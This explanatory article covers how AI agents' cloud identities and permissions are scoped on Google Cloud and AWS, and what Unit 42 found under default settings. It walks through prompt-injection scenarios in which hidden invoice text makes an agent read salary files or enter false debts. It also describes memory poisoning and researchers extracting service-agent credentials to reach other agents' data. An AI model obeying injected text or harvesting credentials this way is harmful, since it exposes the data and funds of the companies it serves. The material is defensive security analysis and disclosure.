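# Limiting and testing what AI agents can reach through their cloud identities

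## What is an AI agent's service identity, and how does it get permissions?

A service identity is an account that a program, rather than a person, uses to access a cloud platform such as Google Cloud or Amazon Web Services (AWS). The permissions that the customer attaches to the identity determine which files the program can read, which databases it can change and which other programs it can start. On Google Cloud, the identity is usually a service account. On AWS, the equivalent is a role, and a running agent uses the permissions of its execution role.

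An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that calls tools in a loop to complete a task that a person has stated in ordinary language. Conventional cloud software also runs under service identities, but an engineer can read its code, list the calls it makes and grant permissions for those calls. An agent's calls depend on the wording of the task and on any text the agent reads while working, so nobody can list them all beforehand. This makes it difficult to establish least privilege, the rule that an identity holds only the permissions its job needs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards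 and Technology, asks the industry how to do so for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable at deployment.

### What an agent can touch in a cloud

Cloud platforms divide a customer's resources into units, usually accounts on AWS and projects on Google Cloud. Google Cloud projects can be grouped into folders within an organisation. A service account, despite its name, is an identity and doesn't hold resources. Storage buckets hold files, and database tables hold rows. A model endpoint is a network service that takes a prompt and returns a model's output. Container registries hold images, sorted into repositories. An image is a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run. Read access to an image lets someone study the program, and permission to replace the image lets them change what the platform runs next.

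Suppose a company runs two agents in one account. The invoice agent reads suppliers' invoices from one bucket, adds a line for each to one table of payments due, and calls one model endpoint. The payroll agent has its own bucket of salary files, a memory store for notes from earlier sessions, and an image repository. The invoice agent needs none of these. The permissions of its service identity determine whether it could still open the salary files, however carefully the company has worded its instructions.

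### From a prompt to a cloud call

An accounts clerk types a request asking the invoice agent to enter today's invoices. The host program, which is the ordinary code that surrounds the model, receives the request and sends it to the model endpoint with a description of the available tools. Here, one tool reads a file and the other adds a row to a table. The model returns structured text containing the name of a tool and its arguments, such as the name of an invoice file, but no file has been read or changed yet.

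The host program then runs the tool, which sends the storage service a request with a token, a string of data that proves which identity is calling. The platform checks the token (authentication) and then checks whether that identity may read that file (authorisation). If it may, the service returns the file, the host program adds the text to the model's input, and the loop starts again with the next call, which writes the row. The platform checks the call to the model endpoint in the same way.

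*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should treat the model's output as an input to the authorisation decision, never as the decision itself. It describes six places where a designer can put a check, from a filter beside the model to the resource itself. Checks near the model have more information about the task, but a call that takes another path can bypass them. Checks at the resource are harder to bypass, but often have only the caller's identity to rely on. For example, the storage service receives the invoice agent's token, the operation and the file name, but not the clerk's sentence. If the model names the wrong file and the agent's identity has permission to read it, the read succeeds.

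### The parts of a permission

AWS's *Processing the request context* breaks an access decision into four parts.

| Part | What it specifies | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The identity that makes the request | The invoice agent's execution role |
| Action | The operation | Read a file |
| Resource | The thing on which the operation acts | Files in the invoice bucket |
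| Condition | Any further requirement | The request comes from the company's network |

All four have to match. In one of Amazon's examples, a policy lets principals with a certain department tag create one named bucket. A request to delete that bucket fails even if the principal has the right tag, and a request to create it fails if the principal has a different department tag or none. AWS refuses any request that no policy allows, and an explicit denial in any applicable policy overrides every allowance. The resource is usually the weak point. A policy can contain a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every resource of a kind, and if a wildcard lets the invoice agent read files in every bucket, the agent can read the salary files too.

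Google Cloud works a little differently. It bundles permissions into roles, and a customer grants a principal a role on a resource rather than a single permission. The grant can therefore be too wide because the role contains operations the agent never needs, or because the customer granted it too high in the hierarchy. A role granted on a project applies to everything inside the project. If the invoice agent holds a file-reading role on the project instead of on its own bucket, it can read the payroll bucket as well, and an administrator who inspects only the payroll bucket's own policy won't see the grant. The full list of who can read a bucket is the union of its policy with those of the project, folders and organisation above it. Both platforms also have permission ceilings, which cap what an identity can do regardless of what else a customer grants it.

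Whoever deploys an agent also chooses its identity. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* describes an identity tied to the individual agent, which Google recommends, and a service account shared across agents. If they choose neither, the agent runs under a service agent, which is a service account that Google creates and manages. If the invoice and payroll agents share one service account, each has all the permissions that either one needs. A new per-agent identity starts with much less access. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, it can use models and reach the agent's own logs, metrics, sessions, memories and sandboxes, and the customer grants the rest.

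On AWS, the permissions a developer needs to create an agent are separate from the permissions the agent runs with. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* lists both sets for AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. The agent runs with the permissions of its execution role, so taking broad rights away from the developer doesn't reduce the agent's own rights. AWS's *Security and access controls* shows that the execution role can cover models, the container registry and logs. Each of these may hold material that belongs to other agents. In 2026 researchers found that default permissions on both companies' agent platforms extended well past a single agent's own resources.

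### Tokens and scopes

The invoice agent needs a token before it can make its first call. In an older arrangement, developers stored a long-lived secret key alongside the code, and anyone who copied the code got the key too. Cloud platforms now run a metadata service that a program can contact from inside the machine it runs on. The program requests a token, the metadata service returns one for the identity attached to that machine, and the program sends the token with each request. The token is temporary, and software libraries usually handle the exchange automatically.

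AgentCore runs each session in its own small virtual machine. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside that machine can obtain the execution role's credentials. Many agents write and run code, and that code can obtain the credentials and call any service the role permits, so the list of tools is a poor guide to what such an agent can do. Amazon advises customers to give the execution role no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent have. Otherwise, a clerk with no right to see salaries could get them through the agent.

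Tokens can also carry scopes, which specify the services or broad kinds of operation a token can be used for. Scopes come from OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing tokens with limited powers. A scope belongs to the token, whereas a permission belongs to an identity and applies to a resource. On Google's virtual machines, a call normally needs both the permission and a scope that covers it. In one Google Cloud example, a machine's service account has an administrator's role over stored files, but the machine's scope is read-only, so by default its requests cannot change the files. If instead the scope covers all of Google Cloud but the account holds three limited roles, the program can do only what those roles allow.

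Relying on scopes as the main barrier would be a mistake. Google calls these machine-level scopes a legacy method, notes that they do not apply to calls over gRPC (a common protocol between programs), and recommends setting a broad scope and controlling access through roles. Google also says that the metadata service by default returns a token with every scope set for the machine's service account, though a program can request a narrower one. Ordinary scopes are also too coarse to limit an agent to today's invoices, for example. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope for reading files does not specify which documents the task concerns or when the task ends.

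### Acting on its own authority or for a user

When the invoice agent runs every night without anyone present, it uses its own token and permissions. When the clerk asks it to find a ticket in her project-tracking software, it can act for her instead. She signs in and consents, and the agent receives a delegated token with some of her rights. Google Cloud distinguishes between the user's identity, the agent's identity and a delegated identity that combines the two. If logging is on, the logs show both the agent and the user for delegated calls, and only the agent for other calls.

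An agent can act under its own permissions even when a user is present. In Google's scheme, an agent uses delegated tokens for external tools such as Jira or GitHub, but it calls Google Cloud's own services under its own identity. So when the clerk asks about a file in a bucket, the platform checks the agent's permission to read it rather than hers. To enforce her permissions, the company has to build its own check or give the agent only permissions that she also has.

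AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* recommends keeping the credentials for the two situations separate. It also recommends proving who the user is with a signed token rather than a bare user identifier. AgentCore can accept a bare identifier but does not verify it with an identity provider, so a careless application could let one user pass as another.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

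Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that a model will process, so that the model follows them as if they came from its operator or user. For example, a supplier with no login could hide a line in an invoice that tells the agent to fetch the salary files and copy them into its next entry. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack on databases, which programmers can prevent by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from everything in its input. David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Filters and training lower the success rate, but Christodorescu and colleagues observe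 that if a check is right 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. They add that a blanket ban on new instructions would break useful behaviour, because agents often need to take up instructions as they work, for example from a tool's documentation.

In a confused deputy problem, as AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines it, an entity without permission for an action gets a more privileged entity to perform it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a case in 1988 involving a compiler, a program that translates code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept statistics, and it also wrote debugging output to any file that a user named. A user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records, though the user had no right to touch them. Hardy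 traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user and its own permission, with no way to keep the two apart. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so that a user could pass on only rights that the user already had.

An agent under prompt injection is a deputy of this kind. It uses the permissions of its execution role to act on the request hidden in the invoice. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, a message in the inbox requests a payment, and the agent passes that request to a second agent without the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. David C thinks conventional software can be fixed but calls language models "inherently confusable". He recommends that a model's privileges drop to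 those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Taken literally, this rule would stop the invoice agent from working, since no supplier may write to the table of payments due. The company can still limit the agent's write access to that table and have a person approve the payments.

If an attacker can sometimes choose the agent's next action, the agent's permissions limit the damage. David C describes the worst case as what the attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools, but for an agent that can run code, the execution role is a better measure. A hijacked invoice agent with access to one bucket, one table and one endpoint could still leak invoices, enter a false debt or run up a bill for model calls. If it had permission to read every bucket and write to every repository in the account, it could also copy the salary files and replace the image that the payroll agent starts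 from.

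## What does least agency require that least privilege does not?

Least agency requires that an agent get only the autonomy its task needs, in addition to least privilege. The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), limits which privileges a program holds. With conventional software, the programmer has also decided when the program will use each one. A bookkeeping script that may add rows to a table adds one row per invoice because it is coded to do so. An agent with the same permission might add one row, none or a hundred, depending on what it reads.

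### How OWASP arrived at the term

OWASP, a software security foundation, listed "excessive agency" among the risks for applications built on language models before it wrote about least agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The entry's example is an assistant that summarises incoming email. The developer has chosen a plug-in that can also send messages, and an attacker's email causes the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. A plug-in that can only read mail would remove the excess functionality, a read-only scope would remove the excess permission, and requiring the user to press "send" on every draft would remove the excess autonomy. Limiting the sending rate would only reduce the damage. Excessive agency has since risen from sixth to third on OWASP's list,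 according to Meiri (2026) in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*.

OWASP (2025) then released a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* on December 9, after working with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered excessive agency, but its leaders felt they had to go deeper into agent security. The first entry on the new list is goal hijack, in which planted text changes what an agent is trying to do. Tool misuse is second, and identity and privilege abuse is third. The other seven are supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

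Least agency is the list's principle for reducing these risks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. ThreatLocker, a security company, reports a wider sense, in which developers also avoid autonomy where it adds no value. In that wider sense, the company in the invoice example should first ask whether it needs an agent. If every supplier uses the same electronic form, an ordinary script could copy the amounts into the table, and a hidden sentence in an invoice would not affect it.

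In *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents*, Velida reproduces the detailed recommendations on tool misuse and applies them to a personal agent that answers questions about health data. One, headed "Least Agency and Least Privilege for Tools", gives each tool a profile of permitted operations, a maximum rate and a list of network destinations. Others call for a person to confirm destructive actions after seeing a preview, and for automatic cut-offs when cost or usage passes a ceiling. All 12 of Velida's tools are read-only. Their code rejects any date range above 365 days and returns at most 50 records per page, whatever the model requests. Velida has not yet capped the number of tool calls in a conversation, so a hijacked agent could still run up a bill by varying its queries.

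### Four separate limits

The company can limit the invoice agent's tools, its identity's permissions, and how long it runs unattended, and can require approval for certain steps. Each of these limits applies at a different point and fails in a different way.

Removing an open-ended tool, such as one that runs any command, prevents a whole class of requests, but an agent that can still run code can bypass the list of tools. Permissions also apply to that code's actions, but they can't distinguish a genuine debt from a false one when both are new rows in the same table.

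When an action needs approval, the host program holds the call the model has requested until a person accepts it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. A limit on unattended running might be a number of hours, calls or pounds, after which the host program stops the agent until someone restarts it. This limits the harm from errors that accumulate, but a single harmful action can finish well before the agent reaches the limit.

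AWS recommends placing fixed controls outside the model, where manipulating the model cannot bypass them, and making them stricter as the agent's autonomy increases. An instruction in the prompt to "ask before paying" is therefore a poor substitute for a host program that cannot pay without approval.

### Agency and autonomy in Amazon's matrix

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published in November 2025, distinguishes agency from autonomy, two words that people often use interchangeably. Agency is what a system is allowed and able to do: which systems it can reach, which operations it can perform and which resources it can change. Autonomy is how far it decides and acts without human intervention. An agent that can perform many operations but needs approval for each has high agency and low autonomy. AWS sorts agents into four scopes and illustrates them with an assistant that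 arranges meetings.

| Scope | Agency | Autonomy | The meeting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | None | None | Finds free times, and a person books the meeting |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Limited | Limited | Proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user approves |
| 3. Supervised agency | High | High | Books the best time after a user's request, without further approval |
| 4. Full agency | Full | Full | Learns from a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet again, and books the session unprompted |

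Amazon and OWASP use "agency" differently. Minimising agency in Amazon's sense mostly means practising least privilege, while OWASP's least agency largely limits what Amazon calls autonomy. Amazon's scoping matrix also raises agency and autonomy together, although its definitions allow them to vary separately. For example, an invoice agent that runs every night with access to one bucket and one table has narrow agency and nearly full autonomy, and none of the matrix's four rows describes it. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes a version with more dimensions.

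### Two invoice agents with the same permissions

Suppose the company builds two versions of the invoice agent. Both can read one bucket, add rows to one table of payments due, and call one model endpoint, and neither can run code. A separate payment program pays everything in the table each night. In the approval design, a clerk starts each run, and the host program holds every proposed row until she has compared it with the invoice. In the unattended design, the agent starts whenever an invoice arrives and writes the rows itself.

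Suppose a supplier sends an invoice on Friday evening with a hidden instruction to add 30 debts of £4,000 each, payable to the supplier, and the model follows it. The unattended agent writes 30 rows, the payment program pays them that night, and the company loses £120,000 before anyone returns on Monday. In the approval design, the 30 rows wait in the clerk's queue beside a single invoice, and no money moves. If she accepts one by mistake, the company loses £4,000.

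A permissions review would show no difference between the two agents. They differ in what OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* calls the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The unattended agent could make false payments for a whole weekend, while the agent that needs approval could only produce a list of proposals.

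Approving 200 invoices a day at a minute each would take the clerk more than three hours, and she may start accepting rows without reading them. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attacker who poisons an entry in an assistant's memory, so that the assistant assures a finance worker that a supplier payment has met policy requirements. The worker then approves a fraudulent payment. The clerk therefore needs to see the original invoice, because the agent's summary of it may be part of the attack.

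Some settings fall between the two designs. If the host program limited writes to one row per invoice, the Friday attack would cost £4,000 even with nobody watching, though the supplier could send more invoices. Delaying payment by a day would leave time to reverse a false entry on working days.

If the agent could run code, the approval design would lose much of its advantage, because a hijacked agent could skip the clerk's queue and write to the table directly. To prevent this, the company could move the write permission from the agent to a small conventional program that writes only approved rows. The two designs would then no longer have the same permissions.

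### A formal theory of least autonomy

The payment program in this example is ordinary software. If it were another agent, the invoice agent could influence payments without permission to make them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) aims to measure this kind of indirect authority.

The theory starts from a tree of the company's resources. The whole enterprise is at the root, at depth 0, with divisions below it and individual files, queues and keys at the ends of the branches. The distance between actions on two different resources is

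d = F × 2^(−(2D + 1))

where D is the depth of the lowest part of the tree that contains both resources, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Before sensitivity, resources that share only the root are 1/2 apart, those in the same top-level division are 1/8 apart, and each further shared level divides the distance by four. Two actions on the same resource are zero apart.

One agent may be able to influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. For a shared resource, Parisel takes the greatest distance between anything the writer can write and anything the reader can read. For a message channel, the calculation covers all the actions of both agents. The link counts if this distance reaches θ, a threshold the company chooses. An agent's effective autonomy is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach through a chain of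 such links.

A system satisfies least autonomy if three conditions hold:

- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions that are further apart than a chosen budget, τ.
- The company has explicitly allowed every link.
- No group of agents meets the test for collusion. A group fails if one member can approve another's access and a chain of influence connects them in either direction, or if influence joins areas that the company has decided to keep apart.

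The main result is that these conditions address distinct risks, so checking agents one at a time is not enough. In Parisel's example, the link threshold θ is 0.21875 and each agent's budget τ is 0.5. One agent can write to wire transfers in the finance division and to a queue of signing authorisations. Another can read that queue and a release manifest in engineering. The greatest distance between them is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875, which meets the link threshold but is well within each agent's budget. The pair still fails because authority over the queue can unlock the manifest. Parisel also proves that lowering θ or adding agents to a group never removes a finding of collusion.

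The theory assumes that the company has described its resources, sensitivities and approval rights accurately. It also assumes the worst case for influence, in which an agent is exposed to every action of every agent it can reach and every message channel works in both directions. The example is constructed, and Parisel leaves the precision of the results and the choice of thresholds to future work.

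Parisel's model does not represent time, conditional approvals or the state of a workflow, so it would give the invoice agent's approval design and unattended design the same score. It also puts no distance between reading a file and deleting it. Parisel's least autonomy measures how permissions combine across agents, while OWASP's least agency is mostly about how freely one agent may use the permissions it has. A company with several connected agents needs to consider both.

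### Is least agency a new name for old rules?

Much of this advice looks familiar. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends approved sets of tools, extra approval for high-impact actions and time-limited access, all as part of least privilege. Separation of duties, the rule that no single party should control every step of a sensitive process, is much older than AI agents. Parisel cites Kuhn's 1997 work on enforcing it through mutually exclusive roles. An auditor who knew both rules could object to the unattended invoice agent without having heard of OWASP, because one identity enters debts and nobody checks them before payment. Moreover, the safest way to build the approval step was to move a permission from the agent to another program.

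The objection is largely right about mechanisms, since least agency relies on permissions, approvals, quotas and timeouts, all of which existed before. But both versions of the invoice agent need permission to add rows, so both can pass a least-privilege review, even though one of them can lose £120,000 in a weekend. Sotiropoulos gives a similar case of an agent with a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items". An attacker's text causes the agent to treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and then emails the affected data out. Each step is within policy and uses a permission the agent properly holds.

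Separation of duties would catch some of these cases, but only if someone had already classified the action as needing two parties. It doesn't determine how many rows an agent may write before anyone looks, how long it may run over a weekend, or whether a script could do the job instead. In older software, the code set the first two limits, and reviewers could read them there. In an agent, the model's output determines both during the run, partly based on text written by outsiders, so a designer has to set the limits deliberately. This is the best reason to give least agency its own name, even if engineers enforce it with old tools.

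### The Five Eyes advice

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) are stricter about where to use agents at all. In joint guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never grant it broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether to simplify or drop a repetitive process before automating it with an agent.

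One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted identity. Narrower permissions would have helped, but so would requiring a person to approve each payment before it is made, and the agencies recommend both.

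Read literally, the advice would rule out many agents that already do consequential work. The guidance itself acknowledges that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Jason Clinton, a deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, argues in *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026) that refusing requests to use agents leads staff to adopt them in secret, leaving the security team with no monitoring data. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. An accounts team that loses its approved invoice agent may well start pasting invoices into an unapproved one.

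The guidance is also less strict than its headline advice. It recommends human approval for high-impact actions and fresh credentials for privileged ones, which would be unnecessary if agents never did such work. Its conclusion describes starting with low-risk tasks and expanding step by step, and it bases its caution on the immaturity of security practices, evaluation methods and standards. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* describes the guidance as addressing high-impact systems in government and critical infrastructure, though the agencies also list industry among their readers.

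The agencies' reasons apply to an agent already in production as much as to a new one, because being in production doesn't make it safer. It is more workable to apply their advice to each action than to the whole agent, and they recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The invoice agent could keep reading invoices and drafting rows while a clerk approves anything that leads to a payment. Clinton warns about refusing agents outright, but a company that made this change would still have its agent and the logs of what it does.

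## What could agents reach under the default permissions of cloud platforms?

In 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published two studies of agents running with their platforms' default permissions. *Double Agents* examined Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's service for running agents, and found that the agent could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. The Hacker News (2026) reported the results in March. The second study, published in April, examined the starter toolkit for AgentCore, Amazon's equivalent service, and found that the agent had permissions over every other AgentCore agent in the customer's account.

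Palo Alto Networks sells products that detect excessive permissions, and it promotes them in both articles. However, documentation from Amazon and Google supports the main findings. Amazon has since added a warning about the roles to its documentation, and according to Google's setup instructions, agents share a service agent by default.

### Three kinds of project on Google Cloud

An agent on Agent Engine doesn't run in the customer's own project. Unit 42 distinguishes three kinds of project:

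- The consumer project belongs to the customer and holds the customer's buckets and other data.
- The producer project belongs to Google and hosts the underlying service, in this case Vertex AI.
- The tenant project also belongs to Google, but it serves a single deployed instance, and the agent runs there.

To use the customer's data, the agent needs an identity that the consumer project accepts. By default, this is the shared service agent. In Unit 42's test, the service agent also had permissions on resources in the tenant project and the producer project, so its token gave access to the customer's files and some of Google's.

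### What the test agent on Google Cloud reached

The researchers built an agent with Google's Agent Development Kit and gave it a tool that returned the service agent's credentials from the metadata service whenever someone called the agent. They used these credentials to act as the service agent.

The researchers wrote the malicious tool themselves, so the study measures what an attacker could do after taking over an agent, not how easily an outsider could take over a well-built one. A company could also end up with a compromised agent by deploying a ready-made one that someone had tampered with, as Unit 42 warns. Prompt injection could have the same result if the agent can run code.

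The service agent could list every bucket in the consumer project and read every file, because it had two permissions for listing and inspecting buckets and two for listing and reading the files in them. A heading in the article describes the agent as becoming a "storage admin". This overstates the result, because an administrator can also change and delete files, and the researchers report only read access.

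If the company in the invoice example had deployed both of its agents this way in one project, a hijacked invoice agent could have copied the salary files, even though nobody at the company had given it access to the payroll bucket. It could not have altered the files with these four permissions.

The service agent could also download restricted container images from Google's producer project. The deployment logs, which the customer can read, contained the name of a private Google repository. Unit 42 downloaded images from it that form the core of the Reasoning Engine, the software that runs the agents. An ordinary customer account could not open the same repositories, so the access came from the service agent's permissions. The service agent could also list the repositories' contents, which revealed restricted images the researchers had not known about.

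Google's deployment process had used one of these repositories, which may be why the identity had access to it. But a running agent has no obvious need to download the platform's own images, and even less need to list the others. Unit 42 argues that an attacker could study the code for further weaknesses or map how Google builds its software. It doesn't report finding such a weakness in the images.

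In the tenant project, Unit 42's researchers could read the buckets that held the agent's deployment files, including the build instructions for its image, its packaged code and a list of its software dependencies. The build instructions contained the names of internal Google projects and buckets. The packaged code used pickle, a Python file format that can run arbitrary code when a program loads it. Someone who could change the pickle file might be able to run code inside the agent's environment and regain access whenever the agent restarted. Unit 42 raises this as a concern but did not test it, and reports only reading the tenant project's files.

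### What stayed closed on Google Cloud

The researchers tried to use the service agent's credentials to open one of the internal buckets named in the build instructions, but Google denied them access. They learned that the bucket existed but obtained none of its data. Unit 42 considers the name sensitive because it could help an attacker plan further steps, though exposing it is much less serious than exposing the customer's files.

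The agent did not reach Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive. The token's scopes covered these services and customers could not edit the scopes, but the service agent had no matching permission by default. Unit 42 describes the missing permission as an effective boundary and the broad scopes as a latent risk, because nothing else would block access if a customer later granted such a permission.

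The complaint about scopes is the weaker part of the study, because Google generally advises setting broad scopes on its virtual machines and relying on roles to limit access. The service agent's role did restrict access to Workspace, but not to storage, because the default role covered every bucket in the project.

The most serious possibility was that a hijacked agent could alter the production images from which Google builds other customers' deployments, and so affect many companies. Unit 42 raised this with Google's security team, which said that controls prevent the service agent from altering production images and that nobody can override them. The researchers tested the restricted bucket directly, but the evidence on production images is Google's assurance.

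### Google's response

Google revised its documentation to explain which resources, accounts and service agents Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account, which they can limit to what the agent needs. Unit 42 adds that Google has changed how the Agent Development Kit deploys agents, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Unit 42 doesn't report that Google removed the storage permissions from the default role.

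Google had disclosed this kind of access before the study. Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, the Chinese edition of its access guide as of May 2025, explains that the permissions of Vertex AI's service agents may include read-only access to all of a project's data in Cloud Storage and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A customer who read this passage closely could have predicted the study's main result for storage, but not the access to Google's own images. Unit 42 fairly responds that the security implications of a documented behaviour may not be obvious.

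### The 2024 finding on the same platform

Unit 42 had found a similar problem on Vertex AI two years earlier. Its *ModeLeak* (2024) describes two weaknesses, one in model training jobs and the other in model deployment.

The first weakness concerned custom jobs, programs that customers run on Vertex AI to train or adjust a model. A job ran in a tenant project under a service agent, much as the 2026 test agent did. That service agent could list all the service accounts in the customer's project, read and change every bucket, and access every BigQuery table. A person therefore needed only the permission to create a custom job to gain this access, because they could run their own code in the job. A manager might have considered that permission routine for a data scientist.

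For the second weakness, the researchers deployed a model altered to give them control of the machine serving it. The service account on that machine had only read permissions in the tenant project, but the researchers could still copy every model deployed from their test project, including the adapters of language models. An adapter is a set of extra weights that customises a general model, and it may encode what the model learned from a company's private data. Google's console had disabled the export button for one of these customised models, but the adapter files were in buckets that the service account could read.

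Google fixed both weaknesses but left the underlying design in place for agents. In the 2026 study, as in the custom-job case, Google ran code supplied by the customer under an identity that Google managed and that had permissions across the customer's whole project. The 2026 study involved a different service agent, which could only read the customer's stored data, whereas the custom-job identity could also write and delete it.

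### What Amazon's starter toolkit granted

The starter toolkit is a command-line program that sets up agents on AgentCore. According to Unit 42, it creates the runtime the agent runs in, a memory store, an image repository and an execution role. The toolkit creates the role only if the developer doesn't supply one.

These roles differ from Google's default service agent in that agents with different names receive separate roles. The toolkit derives part of each role's name from the agent's name, according to *Runtime Permissions*, AWS's guide to the toolkit's permissions. In Unit 42's study, having separate roles did little to isolate the agents, because each role contained wildcards that also covered the other agent's resources.

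The wildcards applied to four kinds of resource:

- **Memories.** An agent could read the stored conversations of any other agent in the account, and could also add to or change them. A false note in the payroll agent's memory could influence its later sessions.
- **Image repositories.** An agent could download any image in the account, including images for programs unrelated to AgentCore. These could contain source code and internal files. The permission did not extend to replacing an image.
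- **Code interpreters.** These are isolated environments in which agents run code. An agent could use any interpreter in the account, and the code would run with the interpreter's permissions instead of the agent's.
- **Agent runtimes.** An agent could start any other agent in the account and send it a request.

The last two gave the agent indirect access. For example, if the payroll agent can read the salary files but the invoice agent can't, the invoice agent could ask the payroll agent for them, which would make the payroll agent a confused deputy. Whether this worked would depend on how the payroll agent checks its callers and what it returns to them. The interpreter route depends on whether the account contains an interpreter with a more powerful role than the agent's.

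### How harmless-looking permissions combined

To read another agent's conversations, a caller needed both the memory permission and the unique identifier of the memory store, which is difficult to guess. Unit 42 calls this obscurity the main barrier between one agent and another's memory.

The permission to download images removed that barrier. The researchers used their agent's role to download another agent's image, and found the identifier of that agent's memory store in a settings file inside the image. Together, the two permissions gave access to the other agent's conversations, although neither would have been enough alone unless the researchers had found the identifier some other way.

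A reviewer who checked the role one permission at a time could easily miss this, because each permission looks routine. An agent on AgentCore often starts from an image, which it needs permission to download, and an agent that keeps notes needs permission to read its memory. But both permissions applied to the whole account. Restricting the first to the invoice agent's own image repository would have kept the payroll agent's identifier hidden, and restricting the second to the invoice agent's own memory store would have made the identifier useless.

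Unit 42 calls the whole set of permissions "Agent God Mode". The name fits the access they give to AgentCore resources, but the study doesn't report access to every service in the account. For example, none of the four wildcards directly covers storage buckets, so the invoice agent would have needed to go through an interpreter or another agent to get the salary files. The study also reports no access to other customers' accounts.

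The published evidence is stronger for downloading another agent's image and recovering the identifier, which the article documents, than for using other interpreters and agents. For those, the article relies mainly on the text of the policy. That text is good evidence of what AWS would allow, but the harm would still depend on what a particular account contained. The security company Mitigant has since turned the weakness into a repeatable test, described in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, in which a malicious agent with the toolkit's wildcard role shares an account with a victim agent.

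### Disclosure and Amazon's response

Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on November 17, 2025. The AWS security team replied the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on December 14, and provided clarifications on January 28, 2026.

AWS then added a warning to its documentation that the default roles were for development and testing and that it did not recommend them for production. In a firmer statement to Unit 42, AWS said that the permissions had a flat structure that does not align with least privilege, and that the roles "should never be used in a production system". AWS advised customers to create a custom role for each production agent.

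AWS published the warning in response to how customers use the roles, and it did not change existing roles. A company that had deployed an agent with the toolkit in October 2025 would still have had the same wildcards in its account afterward, unless someone there read the warning and replaced the role.

### The two platforms compared

The table compares what Unit 42 reported on each platform. "Not reported" means only that the study does not describe such access; the researchers may not have tested for it.

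| Resource | Google Vertex AI Agent Engine | Amazon AgentCore starter toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's storage buckets | Read access to all in the project | No direct access reported |
| Container images | Downloaded restricted Google images | Download access to all repositories in the account |
| Other agents' memories | Not reported | Read and write access to all in the account |
| Code interpreters | Not reported | Could use all in the account |
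| Other agents | Not reported | Could invoke all in the account |
| Provider's deployment files | Read files in the tenant project | Not reported |
| Provider's production images | Could not alter them, according to Google | Not reported |
| Google Workspace | Broad scopes but no matching permission | Does not apply |
| Cause | A shared, Google-managed identity with project-wide permissions | Wildcards in a role that the toolkit created |

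The comparison doesn't establish which platform was safer overall. The Google finding would matter more to a company with sensitive files in the same project as its agents, and the Amazon finding to a company with many agents in one account, particularly if some had much greater powers than others. Google Cloud customers had to replace the identity because Google manages the default role, whereas AWS customers owned the role and could edit it.

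### What Google grants by default now

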